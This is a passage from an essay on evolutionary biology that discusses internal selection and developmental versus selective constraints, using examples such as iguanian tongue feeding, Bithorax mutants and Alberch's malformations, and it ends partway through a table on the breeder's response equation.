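Caponi is right to repeat Whyte's point that a single embryo can reveal a fatal fault. This point is about how biologists obtain evidence. It gives them a good reason to dissect dead embryos as well as count living adults, but it does not mean that they are studying a different process in each case.

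Caponi also answers Lewontin and Caspari by distinguishing internal selection from normalizing selection. He says internal selection removes variants that could not live and reproduce in any environment, while normalizing selection removes variants that fail in a particular population's environment but might do tolerably well elsewhere. But in the description he takes from Dobzhansky, normalizing selection acts on variants that are harmful unconditionally. A variant that is fatal everywhere is the clearest example of an unconditionally harmful one, so Dobzhansky's description does not support the meaning Caponi gives the term.

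### The fly that stays in its cave

Caponi's rule about environments is still worth testing because it challenges Arthur's wing-joint example. Arthur said that good flight is an advantage in all woods and meadows. Caponi asks whether it is an advantage everywhere, and imagines a very dry region with many small, dark, damp caves where some flies lay their eggs. A fly with good wings may leave the cave and dry out, while a fly with a faulty joint stays in the damp passages and survives, so the fault is an advantage there.

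Caponi compares this invented case to the real one of moles, which live underground and descend from an ancestor that resembled a shrew. Without the example of moles, it would be difficult to think of a place where a shrew-like animal could do without reasonable eyesight. He argues that organisms can live in too many different ways for anyone to say that a form that can develop will never have an environment that suits it.

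If the cave is added to the table as a fourth column, sound joints might score 0.7 there and faulty joints 1.0. The profile, which looked flat across the first three environments, would then show the difference reversing. Arthur's definition still covers the joint, since it requires only that the difference stay roughly constant across a wide range of environments, and woods, meadows and scrub are a wide range for a fly. A strict rule that internal selection must be the same in every environment would exclude the wing joint. Whether a profile is flat therefore depends on which environments are in the table, and nothing about the fly or its joint determines which ones to include.

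In another of Caponi's cases, predators become scarcer and food more plentiful in an ordinary meadow. Flies with the faulty joint would suffer less from flying badly, and they might become more common without ever outnumbering the rest. Their figure in the table might rise from 0.6 to 0.9. The fault is still harmful after the change, but how harmful it is depends on the surroundings. Such changes are probably far more common than complete reversals, and they support Arthur's later view that selection depends on the environment to different degrees.

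Whyte's text partly supports Caponi. In 1964 Whyte wrote that clumsy or inefficient types could pass through developmental selection, and that clumsy animals might survive for a long time. A fly that flies badly, but walks, feeds and breeds, seems to be such an animal. So Caponi can fairly say that selection against the faulty joint is not what Whyte meant by internal selection, even if it is what Arthur meant.

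In Caponi's version, a form of development satisfies the coordinative conditions if an organism can complete it and reproduce in at least one possible environment, however rare or sheltered. A change that would kill an amphibious animal but not an aquatic one therefore satisfies them. A chick that could grow up and breed under human protection also satisfies them, even if it would lose its place in a wild nest within hours. A human embryo that develops without most of its brain does not. A fertile person with Down syndrome does, so Caponi attributes the rarity of the syndrome to normalizing selection.

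He admits that nobody could apply the test by trying every environment, because there is no end to them. Instead, a biologist has to examine how the organism develops and conclude that it contains something like a physiological contradiction, a phrase he adapts from Cuvier. He also excludes help from artificial hearts, respirators, transplants and similar technology, since otherwise medicine could make almost any defect acceptable. A warm incubator counts as part of the surroundings and an artificial heart as a repair to the organism, but it is less clear how to classify adding an essential substance to an egg when the embryo cannot make it and would die without it.

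The narrow meaning has a cost for anyone who wants to explain missing forms. In the first table the faulty joint kills no embryos and merely reduces the number of young to 60% of the usual figure. If equal numbers of the two types start out together, then after ten generations there are

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

faulty flies for every sound one, or about six for every thousand. If the same thing happens in nearly every habitat that flies enter, faulty joints will stay rare in all of them. A defect can thus keep a region of morphospace almost empty without being fatal. Arthur and Fusco can count this as internal selection, but Caponi cannot.

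### Improvement by internal selection alone

Caponi argues that internal selection can produce changes that add up over many generations, as well as remove failures. Organisms that copy their genes more faithfully have fewer young with fatal mutations, so faithful copying should spread. Spare copies of an important structure should also spread, because an embryo can survive a fault in one copy by relying on another. Bodies made of fairly separate parts, or modules, should spread too, because a change in one part is less likely to upset the rest. Natural selection may later adapt the spare structures to new uses, so internal selection would make further evolution easier.

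These suggestions are plausible, and they answer the complaint that internal selection is merely a filter. But they do not fit his claim that internal selection involves no comparison. One embryo's survival may not depend on any other's, but faithful copying spreads only because one lineage leaves more survivors than another. Suppose two lineages start at the same size and differ only in that faulty coordination kills 2 of every 100 embryos in the first and 10 of every 100 in the second. The first then keeps 98 young for every 90 in the second each generation, and after ten generations it is about 2.3 times as large.

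Caponi writes that whether an organism passes internal selection does not depend on how it compares with others. He acknowledges that organisms can nonetheless have unequal chances of producing young that pass, and he calls the resulting effect indirect. Unequal chances of leaving viable young are still differences in fitness in the ordinary sense.

Caponi also suggests that internal selection can act alone. When food is plentiful and no more animals hatch than can survive, he thinks Darwinian selection is suspended but safer forms of development can still spread. This assumes that natural selection needs a shortage. Fusco points out that competition in the relevant sense requires only differences in survival and reproduction. A lineage that loses 2 embryos in 100 will outgrow one that loses 10, even if there is food for everyone. Caponi can still claim that internal selection makes no comparisons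 if he limits it to removing failures one at a time, but the spread of safer ways of developing is natural selection, because it depends on differences between lineages.

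## What do Schwenk and Wagner mean by a selective constraint?

Kurt Schwenk, who studies how lizards feed, and the evolutionary biologist Günter Wagner use "selective constraint" to mean a limit that internal selection places on a trait's response to external selection. They treat internal selection as one component of natural selection. They wanted to explain why some traits hardly change for millions of years while the environment changes a great deal. In their view, such a trait has to work with other parts of the body, and internal selection removes variants that work badly with those parts.

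Wagner and Schwenk introduced the idea in a long 2000 chapter, "Evolutionarily Stable Configurations". Schwenk and Wagner (2001), in *Function and the Evolution of Phenotypic Stability*, describe such a configuration as a system of traits that function together, where the standard for each trait is its contribution to what the whole system does. They define external selection, by contrast, as selection that depends on the environment. Arthur's definition of internal selection mentions only the organism's degree of coordination, whereas a biologist who claims to have found an evolutionarily stable configuration has to say which traits belong to it and what they do together. The claim is much narrower than Whyte's, since it concerns one system in one lineage and requires no rules that hold for all life.

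Brigandt reports that constraint became less prominent in evolutionary developmental biology during the 1990s. Schwenk and Wagner helped keep it under discussion with their entry on constraint in Hall and Olson's handbook *Keywords and Concepts in Evolutionary Developmental Biology* and a 2004 chapter, "The Relativism of Constraints on Phenotypic Evolution".

### How joint performance limits change

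Several parts of an animal may share a function, such as seizing prey, and each part works well only if the others have a suitable size, shape and timing. A mutation that changes only one of these parts usually makes the whole system work less well. The animal then catches less food and leaves fewer young, so the mutation becomes rarer. As with Arthur's faulty wing joint, this can happen without any embryo dying.

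An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Let *x* and *y* measure how far two such parts depart from their present sizes, and let the average number of young, compared with the present type, be

1 + 0.02*x* − 0.1(*x* − *y*)².

The term 0.02*x* stands for external selection, which in this environment favours a larger first part. The last term stands for internal selection, which penalizes any mismatch between the parts. If *y* stays at 0, the best value of *x* is only 0.1, and an animal with *x* = 1 leaves 8% fewer young than the present type, because 1 + 0.02 − 0.1 = 0.92. If the environment changes to favour a smaller part, and the external term becomes −0.02*x*, the best value of *x* falls by only 0.2, to −0.1.

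But *y* can rise too. Once *x* has risen slightly, selection favours a slightly larger *y*, which restores the match and allows *x* to rise again. If the two parts have equal and independent heritable variation, they grow together at half the speed at which *x* would grow alone. If ten parts had to match, the speed would be a tenth. A shared function therefore keeps the parts matched, but by itself it only slows the change of the whole set.

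Schwenk and Wagner describe a kind of trait that could stop this growth. It takes part in two functions and cannot be at its best for both. If other parts depend on such a "keystone" trait, its resistance to change may stabilize the entire system. Suppose that the second part in the example also has another function, and that any departure from its present size reduces the number of young by a further 0.1*y*². Growth then stops at *x* = 0.2 and *y* = 0.1. From there, any further change in either part, or in both together, lowers the number of young.

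### Why internal selection "travels with the organism"

A lizard population that spreads from a forest into a desert meets different predators, temperatures and prey, so external selection on it changes. But the lizards' jaws, tongues and throat muscles still have to work together, and a tongue that does not suit the muscles is a handicap in both places. Schwenk and Wagner therefore write that internal selection "travels with the organism wherever it goes". External selection may also change over time, favouring larger tongues in one century and smaller ones in the next, while internal selection opposes a mismatch between tongue and muscles in both.

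A trait can also stay the same because external pressures in opposite directions cancel out. So the fact that a trait stays the same in a changing environment is weak evidence of internal selection unless someone has also shown that mismatched animals do worse.

The need for parts to fit together also doesn't always favour one particular form. *Evolutionary Persistence of Phenotypic Integration* (2006) compared the lower jaws of nine species of shrew. In every species, the parts of the jaw that varied together during development largely matched the parts that functioned together, regardless of how closely related the species were. Yet the shape of the jaw differed between species according to what they ate and how they lived. All shrews need a well-coordinated jaw, but which form works best depends on their diet. Caponi's example of the cave-dwelling fly raised a related difficulty for Arthur.

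An evolutionarily stable configuration therefore needs a function that stays much the same across environments. Feeding with the tongue seems a good candidate if the same kind of tongue can seize very different foods.

### The tongue of iguanian lizards

Wagner and Schwenk's main example is the feeding system of the iguanians, a group of lizards that includes iguanas, agamas, anoles and chameleons. Meyers and Nishikawa (2000) write that all iguanians have a large, fleshy tongue and that, with a few exceptions, they are the only lizards that seize prey with their tongues. Other lizards mostly seize prey with their jaws and use their tongues, which tend to be narrow and forked, to pick up chemical traces of food and other animals.

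An iguanian pushes out its tongue, presses it against an insect and pulls the insect back into its mouth. Schaerlaeken and Herrel note in *The price of being special* that the tongue also moves the food towards the throat. The tongue rests on the hyobranchial apparatus, a set of slender rods in the floor of the mouth and throat, and muscles attached to these rods help move the tongue. The traits that have to work together include the tongue's breadth, fleshiness and sticky surface, the rods and their muscles, and the timing of the jaws.

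A lizard that hatches with an unusually narrow tongue tip touches each insect with less of its tongue, so more insects get away. A longer tongue may be no better if the muscles cannot push it out and pull it back fast enough. Either lizard is likely to catch less food, whether it lives in a forest, a desert or a garden. If so, it will on average leave fewer young than its relatives, and both kinds of tongue will stay rare.

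External selection might still favour a narrower tongue because it would detect chemicals better. According to *Evolution and function of lingual shape in lizards*, the tongue should be very long for chemical sampling, as it is in monitor lizards and many snakes, but for feeding it should be broad at the tip to seize prey, fleshy to handle it, and broad at the base to push it into the gullet. One tongue cannot have both shapes, so the tongue fits the description of a keystone trait.

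The comparative evidence is that iguanians have kept this way of feeding across very different habitats and diets. The Lesser Antillean iguana, for example, seizes leaves with its tongue. Meyers (2002) compared the hyobranchial muscles of three iguanians. Those of a North American fence lizard and a Middle Eastern agama were very similar, apart from one extra muscle in the fence lizard and some differences in the lengths and attachments of others. Jackson's chameleon, which shoots its tongue out at prey, had largely the same parts in a highly modified form.

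Chameleons show that the configuration is stable only in some respects. They still catch prey with the tongue and have most of the same muscles, but the proportions have changed greatly. As the example with *x* and *y* showed, we should expect this when matched parts can change together. Because only some traits stay constant, a biologist has to say beforehand which ones should. Otherwise any iguanian that still catches prey with its tongue could count as support, however different its tongue had become.

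Even the way iguanian lizards feed is less fixed than it looks. Bels and Goosse (1990), in *Comparative Kinematic Analysis of Prey Capture*, recorded the jaw movements of an anole, *Anolis carolinensis*, and found that it caught maggots with its jaws alone. But Hewes and Schwenk, in *A Comparative Study of Lingual Prey Capture in Iguanian and Scincid Lizards*, describe all iguanians as tongue feeders. Both can be right if anoles use their tongues to catch other prey.

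The anole also suggests how the configuration could break down. If a lineage caught more and more of its prey with its jaws, it would lose less food by having a narrow tongue. In the example, this would weaken the penalty for mismatch. If the penalty fell from 0.1 to 0.01 while *y* stayed at 0, the best value of *x* would rise from 0.1 to 1. External selection could then reshape the tongue for chemical sampling. The lineage could not easily return to catching prey with its tongue, because the tongue would no longer be well suited to it.

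The zoologists Eric Pianka and Laurie Vitt think something like this happened about 200 million years ago in the ancestors of geckos, snakes and monitor lizards. The University of Texas at Austin's *Lizard diversity was determined long ago according to Texas, Oklahoma researchers* (2005) describes their argument that the switch to seizing prey with the jaws freed the tongue to evolve in new ways. Geckos, snakes and monitor lizards actively search for food, whereas iguanians mostly wait for it to come to them.

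This history assumes that the common ancestor of living lizards fed with its tongue. Evolutionary trees based on DNA mostly place iguanians among the jaw feeders, close to snakes and monitor lizards. On these trees, either several lineages switched to jaws separately, or the ancestors of iguanians returned to using the tongue. A return is possible, since Hewes and Schwenk report that tongue feeding evolved from jaw feeding in several other lineages. If iguanians returned, their tongues could still be stable now, but Pianka and Vitt's single switch would not explain how the other lizards stopped feeding with theirs.

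All iguanians inherited their feeding system from a common ancestor, so their similarity is closer to one piece of evidence than to hundreds. Schwenk and Wagner warn that a pattern on an evolutionary tree is not by itself evidence of a particular process. Iguanians might lack narrower tongues because embryos rarely develop them, which would be a generative constraint. Or external selection might never have favoured narrower tongues because animals that wait for visible prey gain so little from chemical sampling. To support internal selection, someone would have to show that narrow-tongued hatchlings appear and that they catch less food in several habitats.

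Evidence of this kind was scarce in the field as a whole. In *The ultimate causes of phenotypic integration lost*, a review of the volume that contained the 2004 chapter, Stevan Arnold was puzzled to find no direct tests of Olson and Miller's 1958 proposal that traits vary together because they function together, and so reflect the selection that has acted on them as a set.

### Constraint on what, and compared with what?

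In their 2004 chapter, Schwenk and Wagner argued that "constraint" is a relative term. Anyone who calls something a constraint has to name the trait, the selective process that it limits, and what would have happened without the limit. A complete claim would be that internal selection for seizing prey has limited how much the tongue's width responded to external selection for chemical sampling, and that the tongue would otherwise have become narrower. Saying only that "the tongue is constrained" leaves out the selective process and the alternative outcome.

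If we ask why the tongue and throat muscles work so well together, the same internal selection is a cause. Lizards with poorly matched parts left fewer young, so well-matched parts became common. Internal selection is not a constraint in this explanation, because the explanation involves no other process that it held back.

Amundson made a similar point about random drift in 1994. He thought it natural to call selection a constraint on drift, because selection keeps a trait from changing at random, though some biologists had found this usage puzzling. He added that this did not make selection a developmental constraint.

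| What needs explaining | Process that is limited | Expected without internal selection | Role of internal selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tongue has stayed broad | External selection for chemical sampling | The tongue becomes narrower | Constraint |
| The tongue and throat muscles match | None | The match is poorer | Cause |
| The tongue's shape has not wandered | Random drift | The shape changes at random | Constraint |

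In the numerical example, animals with mismatched parts leave fewer young, and this internal selection can either cause change or constrain it. If a population starts at *x* = 1 while *y* stays at 0, the penalty for mismatch drives *x* down towards 0.1, so internal selection causes the change. If the population starts at 0.1, the same penalty keeps *x* from rising, so internal selection is a constraint on external selection.

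External selection can also limit what internal selection can achieve. For example, if a lizard still needs its tongue to detect chemicals, that need might keep the tongue from becoming even better at seizing prey. Schwenk and Wagner were mainly interested in the opposite case, where internal selection limits external selection, because they wanted to explain why traits stay the same when the environment changes.

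### Is constraint only a matter of description?

Critics can object that the word "constraint" describes the biologist's interests rather than the animal, since the same process counts as a constraint or a cause depending on the question the biologist asks. Amundson, in *Why are developmental constraints "constraints"?*, calls constraint a metaphor and points out that development enables evolutionary change as much as it limits it. The biologist and philosopher Massimo Pigliucci finds the terminology "so baroque as to be comical". He and his colleague Carl Schlichting reduce the limits on evolution to two broad sources, genetic constraints and natural selection. The iguanian tongue would need no special category in their scheme, because natural selection is what limits it.

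Schwenk and Wagner respond by stating explicitly what a constraint is relative to. A train passenger has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the platform, and each is a fact once the reference point is specified. Similarly, a claim about constraint is factual, and can be false, once a biologist has named the trait, the limited process and the expected result. For example, if iguanian tongues would have stayed broad even without their role in catching prey, internal selection did not constrain them.

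This answer rebuts the charge that constraint is arbitrary, but it also makes the claim harder to establish, because nobody can observe the tongue that iguanians would have had without tongue feeding. Biologists have to infer it from other lizards, and many of those search for food by scent, while iguanians mostly wait and watch. If iguanians would have gained nothing from a narrower tongue, external selection did not favor one, and by Schwenk and Wagner's own standard there was no constraint on a response to it. This would be so even though iguanian tongues would be just as stable and animals with defective tongues would still do badly.

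The philosopher Michael Menser (2003) feared that biologists who explained constraint through selection would neglect how development itself shapes the body. In *On the Evolutionary Significance of Developmental Constraints*, he built his own classification partly on Schwenk and Wagner's work and partly on criticism of it. He wanted a more "developmentalist" account, in which the mechanisms of development matter alongside several forms of selection, including internal selection.

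That fear is reasonable if "constraint" comes to mean only internal selection. But generative and selective constraint still differ, even though the term is relative to the selective process being studied. For example, whether any iguanian embryo develops a narrow tongue does not depend on which process a biologist has chosen to study.

Over many generations, however, selection can change which variants arise. Arnold's review cites mathematical work and simulations in which selection on combinations of traits changes how mutations affect those traits and how the traits vary together. If selection keeps favouring a close match between tongue and muscles, mutations that change both together may eventually become more common than mutations that change only one. Mismatched hatchlings would then be rare partly because earlier selection against them had changed how lizards develop.

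## When an embryo dies, was the form never produced or was it selected against?

A fruit fly's thorax has three segments, each with a pair of legs, and the second also carries the wings. The segments of the abdomen have neither. The difference depends on a cluster of genes called the Bithorax complex, which makes the segments towards the tail develop differently from the second segment of the thorax. Fusco describes an embryo in which a mutation has deleted the whole cluster. It is normal from the head to the second thoracic segment, but then repeats that segment all the way to the tail and dies without hatching.

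An adult fly with this body would presumably have legs along its abdomen, and no such adult exists. One biologist might say that fly development cannot produce one. Another might say that the dead embryo was the start of such a fly and that selection removed it.

Vertebrate embryos provide a similar case. A rod of tissue called the notochord lies just below the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. The notochord releases a protein called Sonic Hedgehog, which causes the nearest cells of the neural tube to form a strip along its base, the floor plate. The protein also affects what the rest of the lower tube becomes and acts on the somites, the blocks of tissue that later form vertebrae and muscles. Cao, Garai and colleagues (2024), in *The logic of monsters*, write that mutants with too little Sonic Hedgehog to form a proper neural tube die before maturity, very probably in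 every environment. They think internal selection keeps the protein at a working level.

### Why early changes are so often lethal

A fault in either system is dangerous because so much of later development depends on it. The philosopher William Wimsatt calls the extent of this dependence generative entrenchment. Wimsatt and Schank (2004), in *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability*, draw development as a network in which points stand for parts, processes or events, and arrows run from each point to whatever it affects. One simple measure of a point's entrenchment is the number of other points it affects, directly or indirectly. In one of their example networks, a path leads from point 16 through 13, 19, 14, 17 and 5 to point 3, with other branches along the way. A change at point 16 can therefore upset at least six other points, while a change at point 3 upsets none because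 no arrows leave it.

A small calculation shows how quickly the danger grows. Suppose that a mutation alters one step in development, that each later step which depends on it then has a probability of 0.05 of failing, and that any failure kills the embryo. With *n* dependent steps, the probability of survival is

0.95ⁿ.

That is about 90% with 2 dependent steps, 60% with 10, and 8% with 50. In the simplest models that Wimsatt and Schank discuss, the probability that a change is an improvement also falls exponentially with the number of dependent points.

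The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently, which real steps may not do. If all 50 steps always failed or succeeded together, survival would be 95%. Survival would also be higher if every step had a backup that failed independently with the same probability. A step and its backup would both fail with probability 0.0025, so survival with 50 steps would be about 88%. Wimsatt and Schank accept that duplicate genes, backups and separate modules should reduce entrenchment, and that their models do not deal with them adequately.

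Generative entrenchment explains a selective constraint, despite its name. Wimsatt and Schank showed this with computer simulations based on a model by the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman. In Kauffman's model, 100 networks, each with 20 genes and 20 connections, mutated and reproduced. Each lost connection reduced fitness by the same amount, and after 1,000 generations random connections had replaced about 45% of the good ones. Wimsatt and Schank made the loss of a connection reduce fitness more if more of the network depended on it. Their networks also lost about half of the good connections, but nearly all of the lost connections had little depending on them. Entrenched connections were as likely to mutate as the others, but they lasted because networks that lost them left fewer descendants.

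In several groups, related embryos often differ at first, become more alike at a middle stage when the body plan appears, and then diverge again. Biologists call this pattern the developmental hourglass. If early steps always had the most depending on them, related species should instead be most alike at the start of development and then steadily diverge. Wimsatt and Schank suspect that early steps are entrenched within each lineage, but that different lineages can reach much the same middle stage by different routes. So when a gene acts is only a rough guide to how much damage its loss will do. Much of the activity of the Bithorax genes and the Sonic Hedgehog signal occurs around the middle stage, when related embryos are most alike.

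### Rival names for the same death

Under the broad reading of the 1985 definition, both deaths are developmental constraints. Fusco writes that the fly case fits two categories. "Internal selection" describes why the embryo dies, and "developmental constraint" describes how its death affects the supply of adults.

In 1993 the biologists Hudson Reeve and Paul Sherman included reduced survival in their definition of developmental constraint. In the passage that Cao and colleagues quote, phenotypes are developmentally constrained when the alternatives have lower fitness because they rely on processes that "would seriously disrupt the original developmental program, thereby reducing viability". Reeve and Sherman had noticed that selection maintains many of the features that critics of adaptationism cited as constraints. Their definition covers the dead fly but not a form that no embryo begins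 to develop, because then there is no animal whose viability could fall. Cao and colleagues therefore consider the definition too narrow.

Fusco prefers to draw the line at the start of a new individual, usually a fertilized egg but sometimes a bud or a fragment of the parent. Anything that changes the mix of individuals after that point is sorting, whether it acts on an embryo or an adult. He sees no reason to treat early life as mere preparation for an organism that the environment will test later. He proposes the name "reproductive constraints" for limits on which courses of development can begin. Such constraints can make a course of development impossible, highly probable, or anything in between.

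Shell coiling in the pond snail *Lymnaea* illustrates a reproductive constraint. Substances that the mother puts into the egg determine the direction of the early cell divisions, which determines the direction in which the shell coils. A snail with two copies of the left-coiling version of the gene still coils to the right if its mother had one right-coiling copy. No left-coiling young have died in such a brood, because none began to develop. This constraint can disappear in the next generation, but Fusco thinks constraints that follow from the laws of physics and chemistry could last forever.

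| Definition | Embryo begins the form and dies | No embryo begins the form |
|---|---|---|
| 1985, broad reading | Developmental constraint | Developmental constraint |
| 1985, production only | Not a developmental constraint | Developmental constraint |
| Reeve and Sherman | Developmental constraint | Not covered |
| Fusco | Natural selection | Reproductive constraint |

Reeve and Sherman thus reserve the term "developmental constraint" for cases that Fusco regards as selection. Fusco's distinction is more useful for explaining why a form is missing, because it separates forms that are missing because the animals died from forms that were never produced.

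But a biologist who uses his line has to specify which form is missing. Fusco writes that the way flies specify their abdominal segments does not allow adults with abdominal legs. But the geneticist Edward Lewis described flies with milder mutations in the Bithorax complex that reached adulthood with an extra pair of legs on the first abdominal segment. Flies can therefore develop at least one pair of abdominal legs and survive. The form missing among adults is the one that results from deleting the whole complex.

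### Alberch's argument from malformed animals

Alberch argued in a 1989 paper, from which Cao and colleagues took their title, that malformed animals could show what development can produce. Two-headed vertebrates occasionally appear, but three-headed ones seemingly never do. Cyclopia, in which an animal has a single central eye, is relatively common among malformations in mammals, but having three eyes is not. Alberch assumed that such animals die without breeding, so selection could not have shaped the malformations gradually over many generations. He concluded that the regular patterns among them must come from how embryos develop.

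Alberch used malformations only as evidence. The geneticist Richard Goldschmidt had suggested that an occasional "hopeful monster" might found a new species, but Alberch's argument does not require this. *The Logic of Monsters* (Sánchez Arteaga, 2024) reproduces a diagram in which Alberch summarized his view that mutations and environmental disturbances affect the embryo at random, but its development turns them into a limited number of distinct outcomes. Alberch called this view "internalist".

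Cao and colleagues reply that selection has already acted on the malformations people have recorded. People record an embryo only if it grows large enough to notice, and usually only if it is born or hatches. Three-headed embryos might begin to develop but die while still tiny. The invented counts below show how missing these early deaths could mislead a collector.

| Stage | Two-headed embryos | Three-headed embryos |
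|---|---|---|
| Separate head regions first visible | 100 | 20 |
| Main organs formed | 40 | 0 |
| Hatching | 10 | 0 |

Someone who collected only hatchlings would wrongly conclude that this species cannot produce three heads. To avoid this mistake, Cao and colleagues propose a time-extended morphospace, which adds time as an axis. Each embryo is a line through the forms it takes as it develops, and the line stops if the embryo dies. A collection of hatchlings includes only the embryos whose lines reach the end of the time axis. The fly embryo without its Bithorax complex would appear as a line that leaves the normal path when the segments take on their identities and stops before hatching.

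Alberch had seen part of this need, since his earlier thought experiment included a log of the embryos that died, but his 1989 argument relied on historical records, which contain no such log. Cao and colleagues also object that even an animal that cannot breed comes from a lineage that underwent selection for millions of generations, and that this history affects which malformations can arise. Better records would not remove this objection. A time-extended morphospace is not free of selection either, because embryos die at every stage it covers.

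These objections weaken Alberch's inference from the absence of three-headed animals much more than his inference from the animals that do occur. Embryo deaths can remove forms that fall between one head and two, but only development can give a surviving animal a well-formed second head.

Cyclopia shows how the two explanations combine. A mammal's eyes begin as a single field of cells, which Sonic Hedgehog, a signal from tissue below the front of the brain, helps to split in two. In a common fault, the signal is missing and the field stays whole, producing one central eye. This may also be why three eyes are rare, since failing to split one field into two does not create a third. The way eyes develop therefore explains why cyclopia is common among malformations, and the early death of affected animals explains why no population of one-eyed mammals exists.

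### Bias compared with what?

We call a coin biased by comparing it with a coin that lands on each side half the time. Cao and colleagues argue that biologists have no such comparison for the "bias" in the 1985 definition, because animals produce variants of their form only by developing. They doubt that any evidence could show what limbs would look like without the processes that grow and shape them.

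They write that, in practice, biologists compared real variation with an idealized morphospace in which change in any direction was about equally likely. Following the biologist Isaac Salazar-Ciudad, they call this the isotropic expectation. Breeders can quickly change many measurable traits by selecting for them, which seemed to support this expectation. But breeding experiments show only that much more variation is possible than natural populations display, not that it is equally likely in every direction.

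The choice of axes causes another problem. Suppose that embryos of some species have round eyes whose diameters are spread evenly between 1 and 3 millimetres. A biologist who plots diameter will see no bias. But an eye's volume increases with the cube of its diameter, so the largest eye has 27 times the volume of the smallest. The volume halfway between the two is 14 times the smallest, which corresponds to a diameter of about 2.4 millimetres. About 70% of the eyes are smaller than that, so a biologist who plots the volumes of the same eyes will see a clear bias towards small ones.

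Cao and colleagues also reject the idea that a form, such as a lizard hand with 13 fingers, might be genetically possible but prevented by development. Genes do not make a hand by themselves. Cells also have to divide, move, push on one another and respond to signals, and a change in any of these can alter the result, so there is no separate set of hands that would be possible from genes alone and that development then restricts.

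This objection is a good reason to name a comparison when saying that development biases variation, but biologists can still compare two real systems. For example, frogs and salamanders tended to lose different toes after the same chemical treatment, and biologists can describe that difference without imagining an animal free of development. Cao and colleagues accept comparisons of this kind.

The objection also does not rule out the claim that a form cannot arise. Amundson points out that biologists identify forbidden arrangements of digits by studying how digits develop, so they do not need to survey the arrangements found in nature. He compares development to a universal grammar, a set of rules that could generate endlessly many human languages but would exclude others. A linguist can show that a rule excludes a construction without knowing how often that construction would occur in a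 language without rules. Cao and colleagues accept that development allows only some of the forms that scientists can imagine, but they consider such limits harder to establish than selection, which acts on variants that actually arise.

### Are all constraints really selection?

Shanahan argues in *Why don't zebras have machine guns* (2008) that selection itself explains, with fewer assumptions, the effects that biologists attribute to non-selective constraints. He disputes Gould and Lewontin's view that selection and constraint are separate causes of evolution, but allows that "constraint" may be a useful shorthand.

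His claim fits the fly and vertebrate mutants at the start of this section well. They begin to develop, then die because their parts do not form a working whole. If we call these deaths a constraint and then list constraint and selection as separate causes, we count the same deaths twice. Cao and colleagues think that many apparent developmental constraints, perhaps most, arise in this way.

The claim fails for forms that no embryo begins to develop, because selection has nothing to act on. In the earlier example where every mutant egg developed into an existing form, the new form was missing although no animal had died. The snails that cannot coil left because of their mothers are a real example. The zebra in Shanahan's title is another, since no zebra embryo has ever begun to grow a machine gun. An explanation that mentions only selection is simpler in these cases, but it leaves out why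 the form is missing.

A defender of Shanahan could answer that selection built the developmental systems that now exclude these forms, and in many cases it probably did. Fusco grants that past selection can produce reproductive constraints, but replies that selection over evolutionary time is a different process from the death of embryos in the present generation. We can add that a developmental process may spread for one reason and exclude a form for another. For example, ancestral vertebrates may have left more young because their embryos reliably formed one head. If the process that forms one head also cannot form three, selection could have favoured it even if no three-headed animal ever lived.

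Amundson makes the same point with better evidence, using the example of leaf spirals. He notes that plants obviously benefit when their leaves do not sprout too close together, so selection may well explain why they have some way of spacing them. But Mitchison showed that many different spacing mechanisms would produce Fibonacci spirals. The mathematics of growth explains the spiral pattern, since the plant would probably have had the same spirals whichever mechanism selection had favoured.

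Shanahan is more convincing when he denies that constraint and selection are rival explanations. Evolution by selection always needs a supply of variants, so development and selection both contribute to every result. Cao and colleagues contrast this with lung cancer, which either smoking or air pollution can cause without the other. Gould suggested that selection explains more of the result when variation is plentiful, small and equally likely in every direction, and that the production of variants explains more when variation is limited. Cao and colleagues find this plausible in theory, but think biologists usually know too little about the available variation to apply it.

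### What an early count can settle

Biologists can settle some of these disputes by agreeing on which form to count and at what stage. Suppose that, for the invented table, they agree to count three-headed embryos when separate head regions first become visible. They find 20, so a generative constraint does not explain the absence of three-headed hatchlings. If 90% of ordinary embryos survive to hatch, chance cannot plausibly explain why none of the 20 did, and we can attribute the absence to selection.

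The count is less informative about whether three heads are worse than two. In the table, 10 of the 100 two-headed embryos hatch. If three-headed embryos had the same 10% chance of hatching, the probability that all 20 would die would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A biologist would need more embryos to be confident of a difference.

Fusco points out that selection at any stage limits what is available for selection later. In insects, for example, deaths among the youngest larvae determine which larvae reach the next stage. A biologist who starts counting at the second larval stage may therefore describe the earlier deaths as a constraint on the supply of larvae, while one who counts from the egg would describe them as selection. The two descriptions are compatible as long as both biologists say when they started counting.

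Counting individuals from an earlier stage does not always resolve the disagreement. Suppose that embryos with a certain mutation die as small balls of cells, before they have any heads. By Fusco's rule they were new individuals and their deaths were sorting. Someone who counts a form as produced only when its parts are visible would say that three heads never appeared. Both statements are true, because selection removed the mutants and none of them developed the form. Whether the constraint is selective or generative then depends on what the embryos would have become if they had lived. Their deaths explain the missing form if they would have had three heads, but not if they would have had one or two.

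Finding no embryos of a certain form is weaker evidence than finding some. If a biologist examines a million embryos at the agreed stage and none has begun to form three heads, the biologist can be 95% confident only that fewer than about three in a million do. Development might be unable to produce the form, or the necessary mutation might be very rare.

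## How can the two kinds of constraint be told apart in real animals?

Biologists can investigate a missing form by trying to breed it. In each generation, they pick the animals closest to that form as parents. If the population never changes, development may not be producing the variants needed. If the population changes but reverts once the biologists stop picking parents, the variants exist and something selects against them. An equation that breeders use to predict the effects of selection shows how much these outcomes reveal and when they can mislead.

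### The response equation

The equation gives the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next:

change in trait mean = *G* × β.

For a single trait, *G* is the heritable variance, or how much individuals differ in ways they pass on to their young. The selection gradient, β, is the direction and strength of selection on the trait. If either is zero, the trait stays where it is. *Evolutionary Constraints*, a set of lecture slides, matches these two cases to two possibilities in the 1985 paper by Maynard Smith and colleagues, that development does not supply the variation or that stabilizing selection prevents the change.

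β can be zero because nothing selects on the trait, or because two pressures cancel. To allow for the second possibility, we can split it:

β = β(external) + β(internal).

If a trait has no heritable variance in a population, its change under selection is 0 × β = 0, however strong the selection gradient β is.

In case B the heritable variance is 0.2. The environment favours a larger trait and pushes it up with a strength of 0.3. Internal selection pulls it back towards the value at which the animal's parts work best together. If *z* is the distance from that value, the pull has a strength of 3*z*. The change in each generation is

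0.2 × (0.3 − 3*z*),

which is zero when *z* = 0.1. Now let a breeder add an artificial push of 0.6. The upward push is 0.9 in total, and the trait settles at 0.3. When the breeder stops, the internal pull is three times as strong as the external push, and the trait returns to 0.1.

| Selection on case B | Start | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 | Resting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
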